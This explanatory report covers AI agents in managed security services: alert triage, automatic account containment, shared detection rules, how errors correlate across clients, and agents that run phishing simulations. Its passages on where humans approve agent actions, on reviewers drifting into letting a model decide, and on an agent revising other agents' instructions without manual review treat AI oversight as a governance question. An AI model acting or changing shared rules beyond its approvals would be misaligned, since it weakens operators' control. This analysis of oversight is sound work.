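# Oversight of multi-agent AI systems that act on behalf of many clients

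## What these systems are and why many clients change the problem

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Many organisations have no such team and instead pay a security company, the provider, to keep watch for them. One provider's SOC may serve hundreds to tens of thousands of client organisations. Providers now hand much of the routine work to AI agents, which are language models that look up evidence, judge whether a warning matters and, in some services, lock an account or cut a computer off from the network. Arctic Wolf, one such provider, says its system carries out more than 200,000 investigations a week. Spending ten minutes re-checking each one would occupy more than 800 people full time, so oversight of these systems cannot depend on people reading everything the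 agents do.

### One login, from log entry to disabled account

In an invented example, an accountant logs in to her firm's email from Leeds at 18:10. At 18:40 someone logs in to the same account from São Paulo with the right password. The firm's identity system, which checks passwords and grants access, logs the account, time, network address, device and result of each login, and neither entry is alarming by itself.

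Both lines go to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation and makes them searchable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that a well-configured SIEM also compares the logs with a baseline of ordinary activity and applies detection rules to them. One common rule produces what security staff call an "impossible traveller" alert when nobody could have travelled between the locations of two consecutive logins in the time between them. An alert is a notice that something may be an attack.

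An alert is weak evidence. The rule still fires if the accountant's laptop is only sending its traffic through a server abroad, as many company networks arrange. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases benign triggers. The rule has matched what it should, but the activity is legitimate, and only knowledge of the local circumstances can establish that.

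Someone therefore has to decide whether to close the alert or escalate it, which means passing it to a person for deeper investigation. This decision is called triage. In a conventional SOC, the most junior analysts (tier 1) do the triage, tier 2 investigates the alerts they escalate, and tier 3 searches for attacks that raised no alert. Suppose the tier-1 analyst sees that the São Paulo login came from a device the account had never used, and that four minutes later the session set up a rule forwarding every message with the word "invoice" to an outside address. The analyst escalates the alert, and tier 2 confirms the intrusion and moves to containment, an action that stops a suspected attack. Here that means disabling the account and revoking its open sessions, because a session can stay open after the password used to start it stops working. This locks out the intruder, but it also locks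 out the accountant until someone restores her access.

In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, according to its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026). At that speed, an alert that waits in a queue overnight may be read too late to prevent the theft. Weaknesses in identity, such as stolen logins, were a material factor in nearly 90% of the company's investigations. Both figures come from one company's own incident work.

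### Why organisations buy the service

Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time people before allowing for sick leave, so a firm with two IT staff can't do it. Attackers have no reason to work only during office hours, and Arctic Wolf (2025) reported, from its own operations, that most security alerts now arrive outside those hours.

Managed detection and response (MDR) is security monitoring and response sold as a service. Gartner's *What is managed detection and response?* (2026) describes the buyers as organisations without the skills or maturity to staff a security operations centre around the clock. Under Gartner's definition, the provider must host and run a shared technology platform, staff it at all hours, and be able to contain attacks remotely with actions that its clients have approved beforehand. A client might, for instance,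 let the provider disable any ordinary employee's account without telephoning first, so that the provider can respond at night when nobody at the client is available to approve the action.

Providers keep costs down by sending every client's logs to one platform, where they apply the same detection rules and the same analysts review the results. Some settings differ by client, such as whom to call and which actions the client has pre-authorised. *AI-driven cybersecurity*, an article by EY, which sells these services, describes a platform that the provider keeps improving for all its clients, with faster updates and lower running costs. Sharing also improves security, because an attack pattern that the provider finds at one client can become a detection rule for all the others.

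Outsiders also know less about a client's network. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that external staff easily spot activity that would be abnormal on any network, but may miss subtler signs that only someone familiar with that network would notice. It adds that security teams need the authority to ask users about their own behaviour. For an impossible-traveller alert, the easiest check may be to ask the accountant where she is, but a provider's analyst may not have the authority to ask her.

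Language models have this difficulty too. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and ten of the practitioners worked in managed SOCs. One manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft. A provider would have to explain every client's backup schedule to its model, not just one company's.

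### Scripts, agents and multi-agent systems

Security teams automated parts of this work long before language models. They usually use a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs written procedures called playbooks. In the accountant's case, a playbook might revoke the sessions, disable the account and open a ticket if an impossible-traveller alert concerns someone in finance. It carries out those steps every time, regardless of what a closer look at the logs would have shown.

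An agent, by contrast, is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to reach a goal. Given the same alert, it might first query the SIEM for the account's earlier logins, find an unfamiliar device in the results, and only then decide to check for new mail-forwarding rules. It continues until it reaches a verdict or uses up its allowed searches. Tsegai and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier automation, which could analyse the evidence its designers had arranged for it to receive but did not decide what else to fetch when that evidence was insufficient.

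This freedom makes an agent less predictable. An engineer can read a playbook before switching it on and know what it will do, but the same agent may take different steps on two identical alerts. That is why one practitioner whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed objected to letting a language model raise alarms at all: "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms."

A multi-agent system divides work among agents that have separate roles and pass work or evidence to one another. In the research system *CORTEX* (2025), one agent picks out the relevant lines of investigation, others query the SIEM and threat-intelligence sources for evidence, and another weighs the evidence and decides. *CORTEX* contrasts this design with the more common one, in which a single model reads the logs, fetches context and gives the verdict.

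In commercial systems, an agent often chooses what to investigate and a fixed script carries out the containment. The agents' autonomy also varies widely. The security start-up Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States, and 74% said their SOC had deployed agents, up from 36% in May 2026. Only 30% let agents act with high or full autonomy, while 47% had people carry out or pre-approve the actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. Because the share with agents doubled within months, the two polls may have reached different sorts of respondent. The finding that many more SOCs have agents than let them act with high autonomy is probably more reliable.

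### How to count mistakes

The agent can make two kinds of error in triage. A missed attack is a real attack whose alert the agent closed as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless alert that it escalated. The invented counts below cover 10,000 alerts, 100 of which came from real attacks.

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 90 | 10 (missed attacks) | 100 |
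| Harmless activity | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent escalates, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97.9% here, but it is close to useless because an agent that closed every alert unread would score 99%.

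Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts traced back to true attacks. At that rate, a million alerts would include 100 attacks. The agent in the table would still catch 90 of them and still raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless alerts, but there would be almost 20,000 false alarms, and precision would drop below half a per cent. In the test set that Tsegai and colleagues used, about 18% of alerts are attacks (225 of 1,247), so a precision figure from it would not hold for a queue where attacks are as rare as in that SOC.

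Recall has a different weakness, which is that the provider often can't see it. False alarms come to light when a person investigates them, but a closed alert may get no further look. The ten missed attacks in the table therefore stay unmarked among 9,712 closed alerts until one of them does visible damage. Attacks that never raised an alert do not appear in the table. The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worried about missed attacks more than anything else they expected from language models. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most of the practitioners wanted the models to lean towards false alarms.

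### What changes with many clients

All of this applies to an agent that a single firm runs for itself. Sharing the agent among many clients changes how errors cluster, what one set of credentials can access, and who bears the consequences of a decision.

Suppose each of 10,000 clients gets the same kind of alert once every morning, and the agent misjudges it 1% of the time. That rate doesn't determine how the errors are distributed across clients and days.

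The errors may be independent, each caused by something specific to one client, such as an unusual device name or a gap in its logs. In that case, the agent errs at about 100 of the 10,000 clients on a typical morning. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), just under 10, so nearly every morning has between 70 and 130 errors, and a morning without errors in practice never happens.

The errors may instead have a cause that all the clients share, such as a line in the agent's instructions, a new version of the model, or a faulty list of hostile addresses. The agent would then make no errors on 99 mornings out of 100 and err at all 10,000 clients on the other. The average is still 100 errors a morning, so a provider that advertises a 1% error rate could be describing either situation.

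A trial is a poor way to find a shared fault. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error for each client each morning, and ten clients try it for thirty days. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in the 300 results is about 5%. If a shared fault affects all the clients on the same mornings, the chance of seeing none is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, and recruiting more clients doesn't lower it. Over a full year, the chance of at least one bad morning is 97%.

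Real services fall between these extremes, since clients share a model but not their logs. Even a small correlation between clients' errors can greatly increase the variation in how many clients are affected. If *n* is the number of clients, *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between any two clients' errors (0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are wholly shared), the variance of the number of clients affected is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. With 10,000 clients and a 1% error rate, increasing the correlation from 0 to just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100.

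Clustered errors do more harm than the same number spread out. A provider's staff can sort out 100 wrongly disabled accounts in a day, but 10,000 would swamp them. If the shared error is a blind spot, an attacker who discovers it at one client can use it at the rest. Human SOCs also make shared errors when their rulebook is wrong, but they make them one alert at a time, and an analyst may object. Blackpoint Cyber's agent leaves less time for objections because it can contain a suspicious login in as little as 21 seconds, according to *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026). However, one correction can also repair a shared error for every client.

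Something close to the shared case happened on the weekend of 19 April 2025, though no one reported that an AI agent was involved. Microsoft appears to have switched on a new feature in Entra, the identity system that many organisations' employees use to log in. The feature locks accounts whose passwords have turned up in leaks, which the SANS Internet Storm Center (2025) thought a reasonable enough idea. But administrators at various organisations found accounts locked en masse, including some with unique passwords, and Microsoft attributed this to alerts it had generated by mistake, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes its writer's own lockout. From inside one organisation, the shared fault looked like a local one, because Microsoft's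 service health page showed no fault in Entra and the writer learned only later that many other organisations had the same trouble.

To disable an account at a client, the provider's software needs a key or token that the client's systems accept. If one credential works at many clients, a thief who steals it, or an agent that acts on the wrong client's account, can do damage beyond a single organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the risk of a single point of failure among the drawbacks of outsourcing.

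In a firm with its own SOC, the analyst who isolates a server works for the company that loses the use of it, and will probably hear about the disruption within hours. In MDR, the analyst works for the provider, and the client gave its consent in advance, perhaps months before and in general terms. How much this matters depends on the action. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account matters little, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A SOC manager in the same study pointed to the disruption from blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server. Both worked in-house and could judge by one organisation's standards. A provider has to set a policy for clients whom the same action affects very differently. For example, a locked account is a nuisance to an accountant in a quiet week but a serious problem on the day her clients'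 tax returns are due.

The provider has an incentive to close alerts too readily, because it pays for analysts' time while the client bears most of the damage from a missed attack. It also has an incentive to contain suspected attacks too readily, because it can lose its reputation over a missed attack, while needlessly disabling an account does it almost no harm. Which incentive is stronger presumably depends on the contract and on how easily the client can leave. Another security chief in the interviews asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake, and named the analyst, the SOC manager, the chief information security officer and the vendor as candidates. When a client buys the service from a provider, those candidates are spread across at least two companies.

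## Which security tasks the agents do

What a provider lets an agent do determines how much a client can lose when the agent makes a mistake. In the services on sale in 2026, agents read logs, judge alerts, write detection rules and lock accounts. Providers differ mainly in where they involve a person in these steps, and most of what outsiders know about this comes from the providers' own announcements.

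### Ten agents and one suspicious login

On 2 June 2026, Critical Start (2026), an MDR provider in Dallas, announced SOC AI, a system of ten agents. The description of the workflow and every figure about it come from the company. Suppose the accountant's firm is a client and the São Paulo login has just triggered an impossible-traveller alert.

The alert goes first to the Trusted Behavior Registry, a set of explicit rules for activity that analysts have already confirmed as harmless. One rule might cover logins that pass through the firm's own server abroad. If a rule matches, the alert closes. The registry gives the same answer every time, so it resembles a playbook more than an agent. The attached TBR Agent studies past false alarms and proposes new entries, according to Critical Start's *SOC AI*. A senior analyst writes every entry, according to Critical Start's *We Built the Foundation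 First. That’s the Whole Story* (2026).

An alert that matches no rule goes to the Investigation Agent, which gathers evidence about that one alert, such as reports linking the network address to known attackers, and recommends a verdict to an analyst. The Case Agent looks for related alerts, perhaps one about the new mail-forwarding rule, and proposes treating them as a single incident. An analyst has to agree before the investigation expands to include the extra alerts.

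The Response Agent acts only after the analyst signs off on the verdict. It picks a fixed procedure, such as disabling an account, isolating a computer or ending a running program. It has no direct access to the client's systems and works through a separate automation layer, which is supposed to keep it to these procedures. For a sensitive action, someone at the client must also approve through a phone app. The announcement doesn't define "sensitive". If disabling an account counts as sensitive, locking out the intruder requires approval from one person at the provider and another at the accountant's firm, where both IT staff may have gone home.

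The other six agents improve the service rather than handle individual alerts. The Threat Hunt Agent searches the client's events for attacks that raised no alert, starting from a hypothesis, such as that an intruder in a mailbox will forward invoices to an outside address. The Detection Agent uses the hunt's findings to write new detection rules. The Automation Agent suggests playbooks for work that analysts keep repeating, and the Automation Builder Agent helps engineers write and publish their own. The Insights Agent looks for gaps in coverage and recurring offenders, and an account manager checks its findings before presenting them at a monthly meeting with the client. The AI Engineering Agent uses records of the other agents' performance to propose changes to their instructions.

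Critical Start's general principle is that every agent proposes and a qualified person approves. Its workflow lists that person for widening an investigation, confirming a verdict, authorising a sensitive action and presenting insights, but not for the detection stage, where the registry closes alerts and the Detection Agent writes rules.

Critical Start's *Your SOC, Upgraded* promises a human verdict on every alert, which can therefore apply only to alerts that the registry lets through. Critical Start says the registry filters out about 99.8% of events, and elsewhere it reports more than 2.3 million events per client per day. That would leave about 4,600 events a day for one client, and at the company's figure of ten minutes per investigation, analysts would need more than 760 hours to investigate them all. Presumably, either most of these events never become alerts or the filtering rate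 and the daily volume count different things.

Critical Start's speed claims also need careful reading. The company says the Investigation Agent delivers its output in seconds, but a company blog post two days later puts the time to reach a verdict at about two minutes. Critical Start also advertises a mean time to respond of under 60 seconds. An analyst who investigates for ten minutes can't contain an attack within a minute of the alert, so the company must measure response time from a later point, perhaps from when the analyst confirms the verdict.

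A buyer learns more from the list of approvals than from the number of agents, which depends partly on how Critical Start presents them. One of the company's pages introduces five agents, and elsewhere it names a URL Analysis Agent and a Summary Agent, neither of which is among the ten.

### Services that act before anyone approves

Blackpoint Cyber's agent handles only identity attacks, in which an intruder logs in to a real account. Blackpoint sells mainly to managed service providers (MSPs), firms that run IT for other organisations, so the accountant's firm might receive the service through an MSP rather than directly from Blackpoint.

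Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, from 8 July 2026, describes a machine-learning filter that separates likely threats from ordinary activity in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. If the agent is then confident enough of a threat to pass a set threshold, it suspends the account, forces a password reset and ends the open sessions. Otherwise it sends the case to an analyst with its reasoning. In the accountant's case, the intruder could be locked out before anyone at Blackpoint, the MSP or her firm had seen the alert. In the five-step process in Blackpoint's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*, human involvement comes after containment, when the MSP can phone an analyst. Blackpoint was still validating automatic containment on computers.

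Blackpoint Cyber (2026) claims containment in under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best. The company also reports a 98% cut in containment processing time, based on "early results". It gives no baseline, so the earlier time is a guess, but if that cut produced the two-minute average, containment used to take up to 100 minutes. The fastest attackers in Palo Alto Networks' cases reached data theft in 72 minutes, which would be a good reason to act first.

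The company told Fairfield that it kept the agent at the recommendation stage for months while analysts checked whether they would have taken the actions it recommended. The company described the training data differently in two announcements on the same day. One referred to millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, and the other to nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. Neither states how often the agent suspends an account that nobody had attacked, which is the number a client would most want.

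Pondurance goes further. Pondurance (2026) introduced Kanati, which it describes as a coordinated system of AI agents, on 20 March 2026. On 31 March Pondurance announced a service called MDR Essentials in which Kanati detects, analyses and contains threats without waiting for a person. When it has high confidence that someone has taken over an account, it can automatically

- end all of the account's open sessions in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace;
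- revoke the tokens that let apps and devices stay connected without asking for the password again;
- make the user enrol again in multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), if policy permits;
- restrict or suspend the account until an analyst has reviewed it, in higher-risk cases.

These actions differ in how much they disrupt the user. If the agent is wrong about the accountant, ending her sessions means she only has to log in again, while a suspension keeps her out until an analyst gets to her case. Kanati can also isolate computers. The service logs what it did and immediately tells the client's contacts what it found and what they should do next, whereas Critical Start sends its client a request.

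Pondurance calls the service "fully-autonomous", but Verdict, a business news site, reports that Kanati passes lower-confidence alerts and complex incidents to human analysts. Clients whose regulators restrict AI can also opt out, according to Pondurance's *Meet Kanati*. The company's headline figure of 90% is hard to interpret. The March announcement describes it as an improvement in the time from detection to containment, while the product page describes it as faster threat analysis. These are different measures, since an attack can remain uncontained long after a quick analysis.

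CyberProof, another provider, launched a service in July 2026 and claims that it autonomously handles up to two-thirds of security investigations (Help Net Security, *CyberProof Agentic MXDR Service brings AI agents to managed detection and response*). That figure is a maximum rather than an average, and "handles" could mean anything from closing a harmless alert to disabling an account. The agents also hunt for threats and tune detection rules, and CyberProof says human experts validate the critical risk decisions.

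### Sorting the tasks by consequence

Clients learn more from asking what a mistake in each task would cause than from words like "autonomous", which are of little use because an agent can do one task alone and need permission for the next.

| Task | Examples | What a mistake does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Gathering evidence, summarising threat reports, drafting incident reports | Misleads whoever uses the result | Compare it with the original logs |
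| Judging | Recommending or giving a verdict on an alert | Closes a real attack as harmless, or wastes an analyst's time | Reopen the alert, if someone notices |
| Acting on a client's systems | Ending sessions, disabling accounts, isolating computers | Interrupts work at that client | Restore access, quickly for an account and often slowly for a server |
| Writing rules | Detection rules, registry entries, instructions to other agents | Changes which alerts appear, or how agents judge them, at every client that shares the rule | Withdraw the rule, then recheck everything it affected |

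How separate these tasks are depends on where people review the agents' work. At Critical Start, a mistaken verdict from the Investigation Agent goes to an analyst, who may catch it, but at Blackpoint, a mistaken verdict with high confidence suspends an account, so judging and acting are in effect one task. Even reading can affect later actions. If an agent overlooks the accountant's message telling her IT department that she is flying to Brazil, every later step relies on incomplete evidence.

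Many alerts would get no verdict without an agent. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB carried out for Prophet Security, a seller of AI software for SOCs. The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Sixty per cent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to have put customer data, systems or business at risk. It is fair to compare agents with no investigation, although Prophet Security profits from such findings. An agent that catches only half of the attacks among alerts nobody would have read is still an improvement, provided that people don't start reading fewer of the other alerts.

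### Why a shared detection rule is also an action

A detection rule that reaches every client can have a larger effect than a single containment, such as locking an account. Writing the rule looks safer because it only determines when an alert appears and doesn't touch any client's systems, but the services described above respond to alerts.

Suppose the Detection Agent writes a rule that raises an alert whenever someone forwards invoices to an outside address, and the provider switches it on at 1,000 clients. At many of them, a bookkeeper forwards invoices to an outside accountant every day. If the rule matches an average of five of these emails per client, analysts get 5,000 false alarms a day, and alerts about real attacks wait behind them in the queue. If the service acts before an analyst reviews the alert, some of those bookkeepers could lose access to their accounts, depending on what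 else the agent checks first.

A bad rule for removing alerts is harder to catch than a wrongful account suspension. The suspended user will complain within minutes, but nobody complains about a missing alert. For example, an agent might notice that many impossible-traveller alerts come from employees using a particular commercial VPN, a service that routes their traffic through servers in other countries. A rule to ignore those servers would cut false alarms at every client, but it would also let an attacker who subscribes to the same VPN log in to any of them unnoticed.

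The usual measure of triage would not show this either. In the earlier table, the agent escalated 90 of the 100 real attacks. If a new rule suppresses the alerts from 20 of those attacks and the agent catches 72 of the remaining 80, recall among alerts is still 90%, but the agent now catches only 72% of the original 100 attacks.

People also make the mistake of turning off detection rules because they lack the staff to investigate the alerts. In the ViB survey, 40% of respondents had done so or said they might. Kohgadai points out that this narrows coverage where a team already lacks the capacity to look. An agent that tunes rules can turn them off faster, and a provider can then apply the change to clients whose staff had no part in the decision.

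Writing good rules also requires local knowledge that outsiders often lack. A security engineer who had tried writing rules with a language model told Thurner and colleagues that the model lacked knowledge of the products and mixed things up. No model, however good, can write one rule that fits the environments of 1,000 clients.

Changes to the agents' own instructions belong in the same category. Critical Start's AI Engineering Agent proposes such changes. The company says in its announcement that this reduces manual intervention, but in its blog post it says the system improves "without manual intervention". The difference matters because a faulty instruction is one of the shared faults described earlier. Ordinary SOC practice is stricter than what the blog post describes. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a new playbook goes into official use only after at least two people have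 approved it.

### What practitioners hand over to language models

The providers' claims look ambitious compared with what Thurner and colleagues heard from 25 practitioners in 17 organisations. In interviews between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers asked each practitioner to suggest uses for language models and place them on a grid of impact and feasibility. They also recorded whether each claim came from experience or only from expectation. The practitioners' suggestions covered 15 uses in six groups: security engineering, incident detection, incident analysis, incident response, communication and knowledge management.

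Models did best on reading and writing tasks. Almost all the practitioners found them helpful for summarising threat intelligence, the many daily reports about attackers and their methods. Writing incident reports scored high on both impact and feasibility. At the time of the interview, one engineer's security operations centre (SOC) was testing automated report text and was unsure whether the quality would satisfy its clients. It later told the researchers that it had put the tool into production.

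Most of them rejected models for incident analysis, the main work of the commercial services. They thought the models lacked technical depth and local knowledge, and an analyst who had tried triage with one found it too generic for the clients' individual systems. Some expected models to fail against skilled attackers who use tools nobody has seen before. One SOC manager worried that reviewers get used to a model being right and skip one check after another, until the model is making the decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

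About half of the practitioners blamed unreliable answers on missing context, and one engineer faulted the SOC's "inability" to give the model the right data, so the providers could still be right. The interviews centred on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Many of the practitioners' objections would weaken if an agent could look up a client's login history and list of devices itself, though the objection about unfamiliar attacks would remain.

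They disagreed about automating incident response. One analyst considered automated actions too risky, while another thought that acting late was more dangerous than occasionally acting on a wrong verdict. The security chief of an international company with more than 150,000 employees was already using a language-model application for parts of incident response, including the triage of impossible-traveller alerts like the accountant's. The study doesn't measure how well the application performed.

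The interviews record opinions, and the sample was not random. The researchers found ten participants through their own contacts, and most came from Western Europe. All had used language models and had volunteered for a study about them, so they were probably more favourable to the models than their colleagues were. This makes their reluctance about incident analysis more significant. However, some of them spoke in early 2025, and the models they had tried were much weaker than those of late 2026.

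### How many teams let AI act

Surveys cover more people but use less precise questions. SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed 444 practitioners, and the security vendors Horizon3.ai and Elastic both distribute the results in *2026 SANS SOC Survey*. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them without one, often as individual analysts and with no agreed way of checking the output. These figures include any kind of use, so an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log entry counts as a user even if no AI at that SOC can close an alert.

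The ViB survey for Prophet Security gives more direct evidence of how much authority the AI has. Of its 250 respondents, 40% used AI in their security operations centre and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Among the users, 57% required a person to review every verdict before an alert closed, 40% had senior analysts review a sample of verdicts, and 5% had no formal process. Respondents could name more than one kind of check.

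13% of users limited the AI to read-only triage, and 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out. Another 30% let it carry out only low-risk actions automatically, and the remaining 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. So 43% allowed some automatic action, but Kohgadai reports that nobody granted full unsupervised autonomy. Blackpoint's agent, which has a short list of actions for one kind of attack, would fit within what those 43% allow. It is less clear how Pondurance's claim of fully autonomous operation fits with these answers.

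About 100 of the 250 respondents (40%) were users, so each percentage point among them represents roughly one person. Even if they were a random sample, the 57% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The 43% is consistent with the 30% in the Strike48 poll, which counted only high or full autonomy. Darktrace's *Chapter 3* reports that 74% of security professionals in the company's own survey were limiting AI's autonomy to act until it could explain its output better. Because all three sponsors sell AI for security, their findings of substantial restraint are easier to believe than their adoption rates.

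It is less clear how far these habits carry over to a provider. The median organisation in the ViB survey received about 100 alerts a day, few enough for a small team to review every verdict. A provider with 1,000 such clients would face 100,000 a day. It can promise human review only if a set of rules closes most of the alerts first, as Critical Start's registry does. Those rules then deserve as much scrutiny as the verdicts that people see.

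## How agents train and test clients' employees

The intruder in São Paulo may have got the accountant's password through a phishing email, one that tricked her into entering it on a false login page. Many employers pay a provider to send staff harmless imitations of such emails, known as phishing simulations, and to give a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. KnowBe4 sells this service to more than 70,000 client organisations and now offers agents to run it. It calls them AIDA, but they are unrelated to the research system of the same name by Tsegai and colleagues. Unlike the agents described so far, which work on alerts and accounts, KnowBe4's agents send deceptive messages to a client's own employees and help keep a score for each of them.

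### From one click to the next test

On 24 February 2026, KnowBe4 launched an orchestration agent that coordinates three others (KnowBe4, 2026). The phishing agent writes and sends phishing simulations, the remedial training agent assigns a lesson when an employee fails one, and the ongoing training agent assigns lessons at intervals whether or not anyone has failed.

The agents use a risk score for each employee, which KnowBe4 updates daily. The score rises when an employee clicks a link in a simulation or visits a malicious website, and falls when they report a suspicious email or complete training. Scores range from 10 to 90. Anything up to 40 counts as low risk and anything from 54 up as critical, so a fairly small change can move someone from one label to the other. The score now draws on 316 indicators, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

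Suppose the phishing agent is choosing a test for the accountant. According to KnowBe4's *AIDA Orchestration Technical Overview*, the agent looks at her past failures to find the type of attack she is most likely to fall for, such as a link rather than an attachment. It also uses her job title, demographic data, the time of year and current events. It can write a new message, add the logo of software her firm uses and make the sender's address look like a colleague's. If she has been doing well, the tests gradually get harder.

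If an employee clicks a link in a simulated phishing email, her risk score goes up and the remedial agent picks one lesson that matches the mistake and that she hasn't had in the past 90 days. Finishing the lesson reverses part of the increase. Before her next test, the phishing agent checks her history, which now includes the failure. By default, that test arrives during business hours in her time zone, on a different day from many of her colleagues' tests.

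### What the client still decides

The orchestration agent decides whom to test, how to attack them, what to teach them and when, "all without manual intervention", according to KnowBe4's *Introducing the AIDA Orchestration Agent*. A client can start the agent with one button, which puts every employee into a default plan. A plan is a set of limits for a group of employees and the client's main means of control.

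| Decision | What the agent does by default | What the client can set |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Tests and trains everyone | Groups to include or exclude |
| How often | Chooses for each employee | A fixed frequency |
| What the message contains | Chooses the topic, difficulty and type of attack | Up to ten excluded topics, plus excluded difficulty levels and attack types |
| Which data it uses | Phishing and training history, job details, and events from connected security tools | Whether to leave out the security-tool events |
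| What the lessons contain | Chooses from KnowBe4's library | Maximum length, excluded formats and excluded topics |

The client makes these choices in advance, much as it pre-authorises containment. KnowBe4's guide describes no step for anyone at the client to read a message before it goes out. Administrators can check an activity report to see why the agent chose a test. They can also switch the system off, which cancels unsent tests but can't recall the ones already in employees' inboxes.

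When a client disables KnowBe4's remedial agent, the agent goes into a test mode and records the lessons it would have assigned. A client could review a month of these records before letting the agent assign anything. The guide mentions no such mode for the phishing agent, where it would be more useful because a badly judged message can frighten someone, while an unnecessary lesson wastes a few minutes.

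### Why a falling score proves little

KnowBe4 claims that users of the orchestration agent "reduce their risk score by almost three times compared with non-AIDA customers", but gives no method. Marner (2026), in *From 1% to 26%*, a post on the company's blog, describes the speed of the fall rather than its size, saying that scores fall four times faster. That figure is based on "a select number" of clients. A third KnowBe4 account, *Early Results From KnowBe4’s AI Agents Show Easier Administration* (Grimes, 2026), makes the more modest claim that early users got "similar or better outcomes with less effort".

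Even if the figure of three is accurate, it may be weak evidence of better security, because completing a lesson in itself lowers the score. Marner reports that 20–30% of employees received training without orchestration and 50–60% with it. Suppose each completed lesson takes five points off a person's score but doesn't change how they handle email. The average score would fall by 1.25 points if 25% of employees completed a lesson and by 2.75 points, more than twice as much, if 55% did.

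The agent also chooses the tests used to calculate the score. It adjusts the difficulty for struggling employees, presumably downwards, so they would fail less often before they had learned anything.

The clients that use the agent may also differ from those that don't. By April 2026, only 810 clients had chosen to try it, a little over 1% of the total. Some may have had unusually keen security staff. Others may have signed up after a bad year, in which case their scores would probably have improved anyway. The agent comes only with certain subscriptions, so its users may also own more KnowBe4 products than other clients do. Buying more products can itself lower a client's risk score, because KnowBe4 assumes some risk wherever a client lacks a product to measure it.

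Marner's figures for reporting are more interesting because they measure what employees do. Employees reported 36% of phishing emails with orchestration and 20% without it. The comparison has the same problem of self-selected clients, but a real increase of that size would be valuable because one employee's report can alert the SOC to a message that hundreds of others have received.

### What independent studies found

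The best test of phishing training so far was at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after clicking a link, and the control group saw only an error page.

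Employees in the four training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. Their odds of failing were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The choice of message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy.

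Personalised lessons did no better than generic ones. Two of the training groups got a lesson built around the message they had just fallen for, and the other two got generic advice. The simple average failure rate over the ten messages was about 12% in all four training groups and nearly 14% in the control group. This casts some doubt on personalisation, the selling point of KnowBe4's product, although the trial didn't test the company's method of choosing a separate message for each employee.

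The effect was small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later, but they chose to finish it, so they may already have been more careful.

The hospital's mandatory annual course, which used KnowBe4 material, showed no clear benefit either. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. This comparison wasn't randomised, and it would miss any benefit that lasted longer than a year.

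Training that lowers the click rate by 1.7 percentage points does little to keep an attacker out. If a convincing message reaches 50 employees who each independently have a 12% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.8%. Without the training, each employee's chance of clicking would be 14%, and the chance that at least one clicks would be 99.9%.

In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 replied that such studies are limited and never run the training as his company recommends, with simulations at least once a month. The hospital came close, with eight rounds between January and October. Grimes also said that click rates at KnowBe4's clients fall from more than 30% to under 5%, and acknowledged his bias. KnowBe4 (2026) published a similar before-and-after figure in July, a 79% drop in susceptibility after a year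 of training, based on 42 million simulations.

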